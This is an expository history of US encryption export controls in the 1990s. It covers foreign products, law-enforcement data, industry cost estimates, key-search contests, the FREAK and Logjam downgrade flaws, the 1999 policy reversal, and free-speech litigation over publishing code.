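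At least 167 of the 805 products, about one in five, offered a cipher with longer keys than DES. The most common was Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. Many of the other products still used 56-bit DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. That is a reason to be cautious about how the survey presents its results, but an appendix names the products, so a sceptic could check them.

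Some of these products sold widely. Check Point, an Israeli firm, reported more than 77,000 installations of its network security products by April 1999, though it offered 40-bit and 56-bit ciphers as well as stronger ones. More than 100 financial companies used 128-bit encryption software from the German firm Brokat. Such customers had staff who could choose and install a security product. The survey did not measure how many private individuals had done the same.

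A long list of products is a poor guide to how many people use them. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count during a later dispute over back doors. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) put the number of foreign products at a little over 567, well below the 1999 figure, although far more people were using encryption by then. The two teams may have counted differently, but the number of products evidently does not have to rise when use does.

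### Were the foreign products any good?

In late 1994 the president's national security adviser ordered a study of the foreign market for encryption software, after the industry complained that the controls were hurting sales without helping national security. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *PRD/NSC 48*, the Commerce Department studied the markets while the NSA evaluated foreign software. They finished the study in July 1995, and the government published a censored version the following January.

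The NSA obtained 28 products from 22 foreign makers in 10 countries, and 21 of them advertised DES. The Commerce Department said in a press release that some were less secure than their makers claimed. The executive summary, which Banisar (1996, *EPIC*) sent to the cypherpunks' list, is missing a secret passage where the NSA's results should appear, so readers could not tell how many of the 28 were weak or how weak they were. They had to take the word of an agency that wanted to keep the controls.

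The National Research Council gave more detail. Its committee read brochures and manuals that TIS had collected, and found that several products combined a good cipher with badly chosen keys. One British product accepted a key of a single character and recommended at least six. It used only letters and digits and ignored the difference between capitals and small letters, so each character had 36 possible values. Six characters therefore gave

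36^6 ≈ 2.2 billion possible keys,

which a machine testing a million keys a second could search in 36 minutes. The same machine would need about 2,280 years to try every 56-bit key. An Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The manual for another foreign product suggested that a user might turn the name Bill into the key "billbum".

These faults do not show that American products were better, and the council had no reason to think they were. It cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who got into files protected by four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours. Hoffman and colleagues, whose partners had bought or downloaded many foreign products, judged that the average quality was about the same. But the council's examples weaken the claim that anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it. A buyer who could not judge a product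 might pay for DES and get a key that an agency could find within an hour. At the time of the council's study, even TIS had working copies of fewer than 10 percent of the products it had brochures for.

PGP largely solved this problem for email and files, since it was free and experts could examine its source code. Large governments did not have the problem. The council reported that the major powers used their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect, and that some foreign targets already had effectively unbreakable encryption. Smaller governments and companies were more likely to depend on what they could buy.

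American firms could also help foreigners develop encryption without exporting any themselves. A company could sell a foreign partner the source code of a product without encryption, and the partner could add encryption and sell the result. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese government scientists developing new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything the firm could freely export.

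### What the police encountered

Intelligence agencies do not disclose which targets' messages they failed to read, so most of the public evidence about determined users comes from the police. In 1997, Dorothy Denning, who had supported Clipper, and William Baugh of the contractor Science Applications International Corporation collected cases. They emailed a questionnaire to investigators and computer forensics specialists, and gathered other cases from the FBI and from informal conversations. The sample was not random, and investigators may have been more likely to reply if encryption had hindered one of their cases.

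Denning and Baugh (1997) told senators in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that encryption had not stopped most of the investigations the two had heard about, a less alarming finding than the FBI's warnings. Police often got the key from the suspect, found it on a disk or guessed the password. In other cases they relied on printed copies, witnesses or hidden microphones. Encryption had derailed a few investigations, including two into the theft of intellectual property and one into counterfeiting. It had delayed others by months or years, and in a few cases this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

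The FBI's forensics team estimated that it had encountered encryption in 5 or 6 percent of its 2,000 computer cases in 1996. From this, Denning and Baugh estimated that there were 250 to 500 such cases a year in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide, and thought the number was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year. These figures are rough because they assume that the FBI's percentage applied to every other police force.

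Some foreign criminals had obtained encryption. The Cali drug cartel in Colombia encrypted phone calls, and Dutch gangs hired hackers, who used PGP themselves, to help them encrypt files. The Italian mafia was said to have downloaded PGP. Yet most of the investigators had not seen much encryption among large organised crime groups, which found it troublesome to use and already felt fairly safe from the police. Suspected paedophiles and computer hackers were more likely to have installed PGP, because most of them knew enough about computers.

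Later figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which reports on criminal wiretaps every year and has collected data on encryption since 2001. The table combines state and federal cases.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps officials could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 22, including 7 from earlier years | 4 |
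| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Blaze (2011), in *Wiretapping and Cryptography Today*, used the 2010 figures to argue that the FBI's fears had not come true. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2012* (2013) records the first cases since 2001 in which encryption defeated a wiretap. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) made the same argument as Blaze from the figures for 2015, when officials failed to decrypt about one wiretap in 400. The argument no longer works, because by 2020 the Administrative Office was reporting hundreds of failures a year, and its *Wiretap Report 2025* puts failures at 28 percent of all authorised wiretaps.

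The counts are incomplete. They leave out national security wiretaps and stored data, and prosecutors had sent in no data on 846 of the wiretaps authorised in 2012 or 329 of those in 2025. According to Motherboard, FBI director James Comey and Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates both argued in 2015 that the reports were a bad indicator. Motherboard also quotes an FBI spokesman as saying that police submitted about 4,000 devices for forensic analysis in the six months to March 2016, and that examiners could not unlock about 500 of them. FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress in 1997 that encryption had frustrated five intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996, which is hard to reconcile with the official figures because nobody reported another case until 2012. Freeh may have counted national security wiretaps, or the later reports may have missed some cases.

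A more basic problem with using these figures to judge the export controls is that the controls never restricted what Americans could use at home. The wiretap reports are more useful as evidence of what people do when strong encryption is legal and free. American criminals could have used PGP from 1991, but 19 years later police still seldom met encryption they had to break. Such cases rose sharply after 2015, as phone apps that encrypt messages automatically became common. The reports contain no explanation for the rise, but the timing fits Stewart Baker's 1994 prediction that most criminals would use whatever everyone else used.

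The early numbers were also low because police tapped calls inside the phone company. Blaze explains that by 2010 almost every mobile call was encrypted between the handset and the network, but not inside the phone company. Encryption from one phone to the other kept calls encrypted there too, so police could no longer listen to those calls that way.

### What came with the browser

In the mid-1990s, Netscape sold a boxed version of its Navigator browser in the United States and Canada. This version could encrypt with 128-bit keys and did so by default when it connected to an American server. Netscape also offered a free version online, which it limited to export-grade encryption because foreigners could download it. Downloading was so much easier than buying a box that the weaker version became more common, even among Americans.

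Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. Another large software company sold its main product in separate parts that customers could assemble. The company found no practical way to add an encryption part and still export the rest, so its American customers got much less encryption than they otherwise would have.

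The government also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where a user could plug some in. Otherwise, a company could have sold a program with an empty socket abroad and let the customer fill it with a 128-bit module from Finland or Israel. The regulations did not mention sockets, but companies generally complied with the government's reading.

Such caution extended even to Kerberos, a program that confirms the identity of people logging in to a network. The rules favoured products that only checked identity, but Kerberos could also encrypt a connection, using the same DES code for both. Most sites that offered it therefore removed the encryption code and every call to it. As far as the council knew, nobody had obtained a formal ruling on whether a version that only checked identity qualified for the milder treatment.

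The council concluded that the controls had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". It reasoned that they had clearly limited sales of American encryption abroad, that American products had a large share of the world market, and that foreign firms had not filled the gap. The 1995 Commerce Department and NSA study supports the last point. About 75 percent of the general-purpose software on foreign markets, such as word processors and databases, came from the United States, and the study found no foreign-made general-purpose products that included encryption. Foreign makers competed in specialised security software, which customers usually had to order directly from the manufacturer.

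Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, went further than the council and called the government's use of export control "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography both abroad and at home. Most firms already wanted to ship one version everywhere, and a stronger version for Americans would have shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a later history of the key escrow policy, agrees that the export rules worked in practice as domestic controls.

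Weak defaults also made determined users easier to spot. An interception system has a fraction of a second to either record a message or let it pass. Diffie and Landau point out that when few people encrypt, the encryption itself marks a message as interesting. Someone who used PGP in 1995 hid the contents of an email but signaled that they were worth hiding. If every email program had encrypted automatically, even with 40-bit keys, the encrypted traffic would have overwhelmed the interceptors' storage. The controls could therefore be of some use against people with strong encryption, as long as most others had none.

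### Patents, awkward software and weak demand

Without the controls, people might have been almost as slow to adopt encryption. The council noted that few Americans used it either, although they could legally buy any product. It could not tell how much of this was due to the controls and how much to a lack of interest in security, but thought both probably contributed.

There is plenty of evidence for weak demand. Encryption accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of the software market, according to the 1995 study, and customers who bought a word processor or a database were often unaware that it could encrypt. A company adding encryption also had to spend a lot at the start, and got little benefit until nearly everyone it dealt with had compatible software. Diffie and Landau thought these difficulties made the market fragile and so easier for the government to hold back. On their account, the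 controls were effective partly because demand was weak, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the delay came from the controls and how much from weak demand.

Patents on public-key cryptography were another obstacle. The technical publisher O'Reilly calls them a major barrier to most people and companies that wanted to use the technology. The patent on Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key expired in April 1997, and the RSA patent expired in September 2000. Although these patents applied only in the United States, they could slow adoption in Germany too, because most Germans used American software.

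Netscape had already paid for the necessary licences, written the 128-bit version of Navigator and put it on sale, but it gave most of its users a 40-bit version because of the export rules. This is the clearest evidence that the controls made encryption weaker, as opposed to rarer. It is unclear whether Americans who downloaded the weak version did not care about the difference or did not know about it, but either way they would have got the strong version if Netscape had been free to put it online for everyone.

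A fair test of the controls' wider effect would compare similar products or customers that differed only in whether the controls applied. Banks come close to providing that comparison, since the government let them get encryption products of any strength for money transactions. But banks had more reason than most to want encryption, and they were its main customers when the government created the exemption, so their example cannot show what a shop or a law firm would have done with the same freedom.

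If the export controls were the main thing holding encryption back, its use should have spread quickly after the rules changed in January 2000. Blaze writes that use by ordinary people "exploded" after 2000, mostly in web transactions and mobile calls. But email and landline calls were still largely unencrypted in 2011, and the export rules can hardly explain that lack of encryption by themselves. The growth after 2000 may also have had other causes, because the RSA patent expired eight months after the rules changed and online shopping was growing at the same time. Engineers had designed much of the internet in the 1990s, when government policy discouraged them from building encryption in, so some of the delay the controls caused may have continued after they ended.

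Companies' product plans from the 1990s would be the most useful evidence, because they would show which features engineers had proposed and why managers dropped them. The 1995 study looked for such effects with a questionnaire sent to 206 software vendors and other interested parties. It received 71 replies, including 36 completed surveys from makers of encryption software, but most of the companies could not or would not quantify the effects. Only seven used the State Department's licensing system, and the department had refused licences to only two. Those numbers alone understate the effect of the controls, because many respondents had avoided applying at all. Larger firms used a cipher that they knew would pass or made two versions, and many small security firms sold only to Americans. The study acknowledged that the controls might have kept strong encryption out of some mass-market products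 in the United States, but said that availability there depended mainly on demand.

### Was the effect negligible?

The government has never published a measure of what it gained from the controls. The censored study omits one secret passage from its discussion of economic effects and another on foreign products, and Denning and Baugh left out NSA operations because the information was classified. Supporters told the National Research Council that much of the traffic the United States intercepted was still unencrypted. This shows that the agencies had traffic they could read, but not that they learned anything important from it or that the controls were the reason they could read it.

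In their 2002 article *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, Diffie and Landau judged that the policy had succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. But for much of that time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, so the controls had little to prevent. The harder test came in the 1990s, when companies began to want encryption in ordinary products. Diffie and Landau also pointed out that the NSA agreed to relax the controls in 2000 even though everyone expected this to make some traffic unreadable. The agency may have thought the remaining benefit was small, or seen that it was going to lose the argument anyway.

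The controls had almost no effect on the strength of the major powers' own encryption. They also did little to weaken the encryption of individuals who could install PGP or organisations that could hire someone to install it, although they may have made these users' encrypted messages easier to notice. Wolfe's "futile" is a fair description for these groups, but less fair for buyers who wanted security and could not recognise it. The controls kept those buyers away from well-known American brands, and some bought foreign products with keys that an agency could guess.

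The controls had a large effect on people who used a browser without modifying it. Netscape was selling 128-bit encryption to Americans by February 1996, but the government did not generally allow its export until January 2000. Foreigners therefore waited almost four years for this protection unless they worked for an exempt company or installed an add-on. Many Americans also went without it because they had downloaded the export version. The controls probably mattered less for email and landline calls, since both were still largely unencrypted more than a decade after the rules changed.

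## What the controls cost, and why they were dropped

The makers of those weakened browsers and programs complained to Congress throughout the 1990s that the export rules were costing them sales. Their largest forecast was $60 billion in losses for 2000 alone. A survey of known losses in 1993 found only $160 million. The rules also did harm that no forecast included, some of which came to light only in 2015, when researchers found that ordinary websites still accepted export-grade encryption.

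### What the forecasts counted

The $60 billion figure comes from a December 1995 study sponsored by the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T. The study estimated that in 2000 the controls would put at risk $3 billion to $6 billion in revenue from encryption products, and $30 billion to $60 billion from the computer systems sold with them. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), a newspaper brief reposted to the cypherpunks' list, reported the $60 billion upper estimate as a prediction that American firms would lose up to 30 percent of $200 billion in sales.

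The larger range assumes that a foreign customer who cannot get strong encryption from an American firm will buy the whole computer system elsewhere. Some would, but a $60 billion loss would require a great many to do so. American firms made about half of their sales abroad, according to the National Research Council. If the same share of the $200 billion was foreign, they would have lost three-fifths of their foreign business over one feature. The government relaxed the controls in January 2000, so nobody could test the forecast.

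The Defense and Commerce Departments funded the council's study, which estimated the size of the market the controls affected rather than the sales lost to them. The lowest defensible estimate was a few hundred million dollars, the annual sales of products that do nothing but security. The highest was many tens of billions, the sales of all hardware and software that might include encryption. The council could not narrow this range to within a factor of 100 and thought it too wide to base a policy on. But it did not dismiss the industry's complaint, and it called even the low figure "not a trivial" sum and expected it to grow quickly.

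In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Its study added up several kinds of loss, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* lists:

- lost sales of encryption products
- slower growth in industries that depend on encryption
- savings that companies would miss by not moving work onto the internet and private networks
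- indirect effects on the rest of the economy

Lost sales of encryption software made up only about $9 billion of the total, according to *Edupage, 21 May 1998*, a news digest forwarded by Metzger (1998). The rest depended on guesses about how fast online business would have grown with better encryption. Erik Olbeter, the study's main author, called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry, according to *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998). His description covers only the institute, and the news reports did not name its donors.

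A Netly News item, circulated by McCullagh (1998) in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, raised the question of whether the institute's total was just "someone's best guesses". It reported that a key escrow system would raise that total to $140 billion, which implies an extra cost of about $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that compulsory escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year.

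| Estimate | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Encryption product sales at risk in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Sales of associated computer systems at risk in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
| National Research Council, 1996 | Yearly sales of security-only products | A few hundred million dollars |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Lost encryption software sales, 1998–2002 | $9 billion |
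| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | All losses to the economy, 1998–2002 | $35–96 billion |

The estimates for encryption products alone are much closer together. The institute's $9 billion averages $1.8 billion a year, which is between the council's market figure and the companies' forecast for 2000. Market growth could explain part of the remaining gap. The largest totals come from counting whole computer systems, or the growth of online commerce, as encryption sales.

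Even a single lost sale is hard to identify. A firm has fairly good evidence if a customer asks for stronger encryption and turns down its 40-bit product. But a firm may also decline to bid because it expects the licence to come too late, or a customer may avoid American suppliers without telling them why. It is also unclear how much of the price to count as a loss. The National Research Council thought that Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and messages within a company, could not have sold without encryption, but customers bought it to work together. The Software Publishers Association told the council of a company that had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES to a foreign firm. But the same association cited the survey that found only $160 million in known losses for all of 1993.

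Lost sales are also a poor measure of the cost to the country, because the engineers and money can go into other products. In a general analysis of export controls, the Congressional Research Service said that the economic cost is usually a fraction of the lost sales. It estimated this loss at $500 million to $14 billion in recent years for all American controls on civilian goods. The Economic Strategy Institute's total for encryption alone averages $7 billion to $19 billion a year. That total includes growth that never happened, which the other figure leaves out, but the comparison still suggests that the institute's upper range was too high. A loss of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, perhaps rising to a few billion by the end of the decade, fits the evidence better.

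### Second versions, delays and work sent abroad

A company that wanted to sell strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad needed two versions of its product. Changing the key length was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting both versions cost far more, especially if the program ran on many kinds of computer. The National Research Council gave the example of a program that ran on 50 kinds of computer, for which a second version meant supporting 100 variants.

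Lotus tried a compromise in 1996. The foreign edition of Notes used 64-bit keys, but it encrypted 24 bits of each key with a public key belonging to the NSA and attached the result to the message. The NSA therefore had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64. This protected customers against ordinary thieves, but it also confirmed the suspicion that American software was open to American spies. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that the country's parliament and tax authority were using this edition.

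The rules also affected how programs were written. Engineers normally keep separate functions in separate modules so that they can repair or replace one without disturbing the others. One major vendor told the council that it hesitated to do this with encryption, even deep inside a product. It feared that officials would refuse the export because a skilled user could find the boundary and put in a stronger module. The alternative was to spread the encryption through the rest of the program, which made a second version almost a separate product.

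Vendors and officials disagreed about how long licences took. Officials cited decisions within days or weeks of receiving a formal application, but vendors also counted the months of negotiation beforehand, in which the NSA told them what to change. One company wanted to use its own strongly encrypted software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts promised that approval would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

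Some delays affected security directly. Intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files at a multinational company's customer-support offices in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

Companies could avoid these problems by having foreigners do the work. A large American bank found that if one US citizen worked on its encryption software in England, the software could fall under American controls, so the bank had a reason to keep Americans off the project. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had developed its own version of PGP from the published books. The Congressional Research Service reports that a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name and that Network Associates gave no technical help, to stay within the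 law. In 1999 RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary and hired two local programmers who had written a popular free encryption library.

OpenBSD, a free operating system, included strong encryption because its developers kept that work out of the United States. Theo de Raadt ran the project from Calgary, and Canada allowed the export of free encryption software without a licence. Programmers outside the United States wrote the encryption code. The US controls excluded American volunteers from this work, for which OpenBSD became best known, though they could contribute to the rest of the system. The controls did not drive the project abroad, since de Raadt already lived in Calgary when he started it in 1995.

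Foreign competitors gained as well. Stanford University's *Current Risks*, a student project, says the German banking-software firm Brokat rose because no American rival could offer strong encryption. This is plausible, though German banks might have preferred a German supplier anyway. Nobody counted the jobs that moved or the American products that were never released because of the controls.

### From eight days to three and a half hours

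People without any secret equipment broke export-grade encryption several times in the 1990s, and each time they published how long it took.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Volunteers' computers across the internet | Under 32 hours |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
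| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 idle workstations | 3.5 hours |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One special machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

In *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995), Damien Doligez of INRIA announced that he had broken the encryption on a Netscape session, though another group had found the same key two hours earlier. Netscape replied that decrypting one session would take at least $10,000 of computing. Five months later, the maker of a graphics computer put the cost at $584. That was too much to spend on stealing one credit card number, but very little to spend on reading a rival company's bid for a large contract.

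In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won the 40-bit contest on the day it opened, using idle university computers that tested 100 billion keys an hour. The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key" (Goldberg 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*). He found the key about a third of the way through a search that would have taken at most 11 hours. A group led by students in Zurich, using about 1,200 machines, finished minutes after him, according to Clayton, a Cambridge researcher.

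Officials still maintained that 56-bit DES was safe from almost everyone. They claimed that breaking a single DES message would take months or need computers costing millions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to test that claim (EFF, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 1998). Its more than 37,000 search units together tested 92 billion keys a second (*DES Key Search Project*), enough to try all the 56-bit keys in about nine days, or all the 40-bit keys in 12 seconds. In RSA's July 1998 contest, it found the key after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. Most of the money had gone on design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

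These contests showed what an attacker could do, but not that thieves were doing it, and thieves had easier methods. In September 1995 Goldberg and another Berkeley student, David Wagner, discovered that Netscape's browser chose its keys so predictably that one workstation could find them within hours. The flaw also affected the 128-bit version. Still, the contests discredited the idea behind the 56-bit limit, that some key length would be strong enough for business and weak enough for the NSA. If a small charity could break DES in three days, no business could rely on it against a foreign government.

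### FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s, websites had to accept weak, export-grade ciphers so that customers with export browsers could connect. After the rules changed in 2000, hardly anyone needed these ciphers, but many website operators never turned them off. A browser and a website have to agree on a cipher before they can encrypt anything, so an attacker can read and alter the messages they use to agree.

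In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions announced a flaw they called FREAK. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to defuse a simmering crypto war* traces it to compliance with the American export rules. It could harm someone with a modern browser who had never used export-grade encryption. An attacker who controlled the connection, perhaps through the wifi in a café, could proceed as follows:

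1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, and the attacker alters the request to ask for the export-grade kind.
2. The website sends back a 512-bit public key, the longest that the 1992 export terms allowed, and signs it with its proper, longer key.
3. The browser ought to reject the short key because it did not ask for one. Safari, the Android browser and several others had a bug that made them accept it.
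4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number to get the matching private key. By 2015 this took about seven hours and $100 worth of rented computing. Many websites used one short key for days or longer, so the attacker could do the work in advance.
5. The browser encrypts the secret for the session with the short key. The attacker decrypts it, and can then read or change everything that passes between the two.

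Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the web when the flaw became public. They found that 36.7 percent of encrypted websites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. Visitors to these sites were at risk only if their browsers also had the bug.

An overlapping group of researchers announced Logjam that May. It attacked the Diffie-Hellman exchange, the method Ann and Ben used to agree on the number 14, and did not depend on a browser bug. The attacker again altered the browser's request so that the website used a 512-bit export-grade prime. The website signed its numbers, but the signature did not cover the choice of an export-grade exchange, so the browser treated them as part of an ordinary exchange with a small prime.

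The attacker then had to work out the secret power, as an eavesdropper on Ann and Ben would. Most of that work depends only on the prime, so the researchers could do it in advance. They spent about a week on one prime and could then break each connection that used it in about a minute. Website operators had mostly taken their primes from the same few software packages, and 82 percent of the vulnerable sites shared a single 512-bit prime. Among the million most popular sites, 8.4 percent of the encrypted ones were vulnerable.

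Browser makers fixed both flaws by refusing short keys and small primes. The export rules were only partly to blame, since nobody had to keep the weak methods for 15 years after the rules changed, and the FREAK bug was a programming mistake. But without the rules, developers would have had no reason to build a weak mode into software that already had a strong one. The companies had not accounted for this harm in their forecasts, nor had the government in defending the controls, and it affected Americans as well as foreigners.

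### Why the government gave way

By the spring of 1998 the Commerce Department was openly unhappy with the policy. Secretary William Daley, releasing a report on electronic commerce, said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. William Reinsch, who ran the Bureau of Export Administration, told a congressional group that the administration no longer wanted a law on encryption. He also complained that the policy's critics at the Economic Strategy Institute offered "no constructive alternative" (quoted in Oldfield 1998, *Bytes*). Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security blamed the security agencies, saying "the NSA and FBI never find any compromises acceptable."

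The FBI had made compromise harder in September 1997, when its director, Louis Freeh, asked the Senate to require key recovery in encryption products made or sold in the United States. Vice President Gore replied that this was the FBI's view, not a change of policy. But the testimony made it harder to present the export rules as a purely foreign matter and gave people who exported nothing a reason to join the opposition. Americans for Computer Privacy, founded in March 1998, brought together more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, America Online, the National Rifle Association and a law-enforcement group.

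This coalition had many allies in Congress, but they could not pass a bill. The SAFE Act of 1999, which would have relaxed the export rules, had 257 co-sponsors, well over half of the House. Five committees then each produced their own version, and the versions from the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees would have increased the president's power to restrict exports. The House never voted on any of the five. The same thing had happened to the previous SAFE Act in 1997.

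Two Senate bills are better evidence that opinion was moving. In 1997 Senator John McCain sponsored a bill that generally required key recovery for products stronger than 56 bits, which was close to the administration's position. In April 1999 he introduced the PROTECT Act with three senators who had opposed that approach. It would have lifted export controls on 64-bit products at once and, by 2002, on 128-bit products using a new federal standard. A sponsor told a Senate hearing that the bill would also lift controls on strong products whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available.

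The Defense and Justice Departments opposed both bills that summer. But in September the administration announced that it would allow exports of encryption with any key length. This went further than PROTECT's immediate limit, so fear of that bill cannot fully explain the change. The administration may have preferred to act itself because a regulation could preserve the government's review of products and be tightened later, whereas an act of Congress would have removed some of that discretion. Gore, who announced the change, was also running for president and had good reason to want Silicon Valley's support.

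Other governments' policies had changed too. Key recovery could work internationally only if other governments also required it, and few did. In 1999 France, which had some of Europe's strictest rules, began to let its citizens use 128-bit encryption, and Germany declared that it would not restrict encryption at home. EPIC's survey that year found that people in most countries could make, use and sell encryption freely. The hundreds of foreign encryption products on the market had been a weak argument against the US controls while few people used them, but the argument grew stronger as companies moved their business online and began to choose suppliers.

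The order in which the government made exceptions suggests that electronic commerce mattered a great deal. In July 1998 the administration promised strong encryption without key recovery first to banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries with acceptable money-laundering laws, according to an earlier briefing by the Congressional Research Service. Insurers, health organisations and online merchants followed within months. Each exception made the next harder to refuse, because a bank's customers, suppliers and insurers all needed to exchange the same kind of information with it. The National Research Council had already observed in 1996 that connections between other businesses might become as important as banking networks.

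Two months after the EFF machine broke DES, the government stopped demanding key recovery from companies in return for permission to export 56-bit encryption. The timing does not prove a connection, since the two-year permission was due to expire that December and officials had to replace it. But the permission had become a much weaker bargaining tool, because companies were unlikely to build key recovery just to export a cipher that an advocacy group had recently broken.

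The government was also losing in court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code. The ruling may help explain why the new rules were so lenient on source code that anyone could use. It does not explain the other changes well, because it did not give Microsoft or Netscape a right to sell finished products abroad.

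Meanwhile, the security agencies had begun to look for other ways to access messages. At the September announcement, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters that the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new policy and that it needed strong encryption to protect its own networks. Hamre had an interest in presenting a retreat as planned, and the department had been fighting the bills in Congress only weeks earlier. But his claim has some merit, because the armed forces were buying more and more commercial software and would have suffered from its weaknesses.

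The FBI got a promise of help with decryption. Five days after the announcement, President Clinton sent Congress a draft law with $80 million over four years for an FBI technical centre. The draft would also have let the government keep its decryption methods secret in court and protected its access to keys held by third parties. No member introduced it in that Congress, but it shows that the administration had moved from trying to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products to paying specialists to get around it in particular cases.

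In 1996 the administration was still using export permission to promote key recovery, and it held out for almost three more years. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), writing in the debate over AI export controls, gives a simpler account. It dates the loosening to 1996, once it was clear that the controls left innocent users abroad less secure and hurt American competitiveness, with little evidence that they worked. But the harm to users and companies was already well known by then. Between 1996 and 1999 the situation changed in other ways, as key recovery failed to attract customers or foreign governments, 56-bit encryption stopped being a credible compromise, and far more commerce came to depend on the internet. Lobbying and the bills in Congress increased the pressure to act, but they had not been enough in 1997.

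### What survived

The government kept its authority over encryption exports. Under the January 2000 rules, a company still had to submit most new products to the Bureau of Export Administration, which reviewed and classified them. The classification determined who could buy the product and what the company had to report. Exporters of many products with keys longer than 64 bits had to report their foreign sales to the bureau regularly. Sales to the seven barred countries and some sales to foreign governments still required a licence.

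These requirements still served one of the two purposes that officials had described to the National Research Council. The government could no longer do much to delay the spread of strong encryption, but it could still learn what American companies were building and where they sold it. For a large company, complying was mostly paperwork. Privacy groups were still dissatisfied because they wanted Congress to write the new freedom into law, so that a later administration could not withdraw it by regulation.

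Congress never did so, but later administrations loosened the rules further. In 2010 the Commerce Department let companies classify many products themselves and send in a yearly list of them. In 2021 it stopped requiring notice from authors who published encryption source code, unless the code used non-standard cryptography.

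## Whether publishing code is protected speech

Encryption developers won the freedom to publish their code through changes to the regulations, not a final court ruling. Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued in the 1990s for the right to export source code. Karn lost in the trial court, while Bernstein and Junger won on appeal, but no case produced a binding ruling that the export controls were unconstitutional. The three cases are still the closest precedents for judging a rule against publishing model weights or agent programs.

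### When the government may require a licence

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which restrict speech before it is published. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit explained in Bernstein's case that people who need an official's approval to publish tend to censor themselves, and that a licensing system can hide an official's abuse of power.

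The Supreme Court nevertheless allows some licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, it set out three safeguards:

1. The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The official must go to court to stop the publication, and must prove the case there.

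Judges disagree about whether the third safeguard applies to every licensing scheme. The licensing official also needs clear criteria, because an official who may refuse a licence in "the public interest" can refuse it for almost any reason.

The government can block a publication on national security grounds only if publishing it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a rare case in which the government met the standard. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

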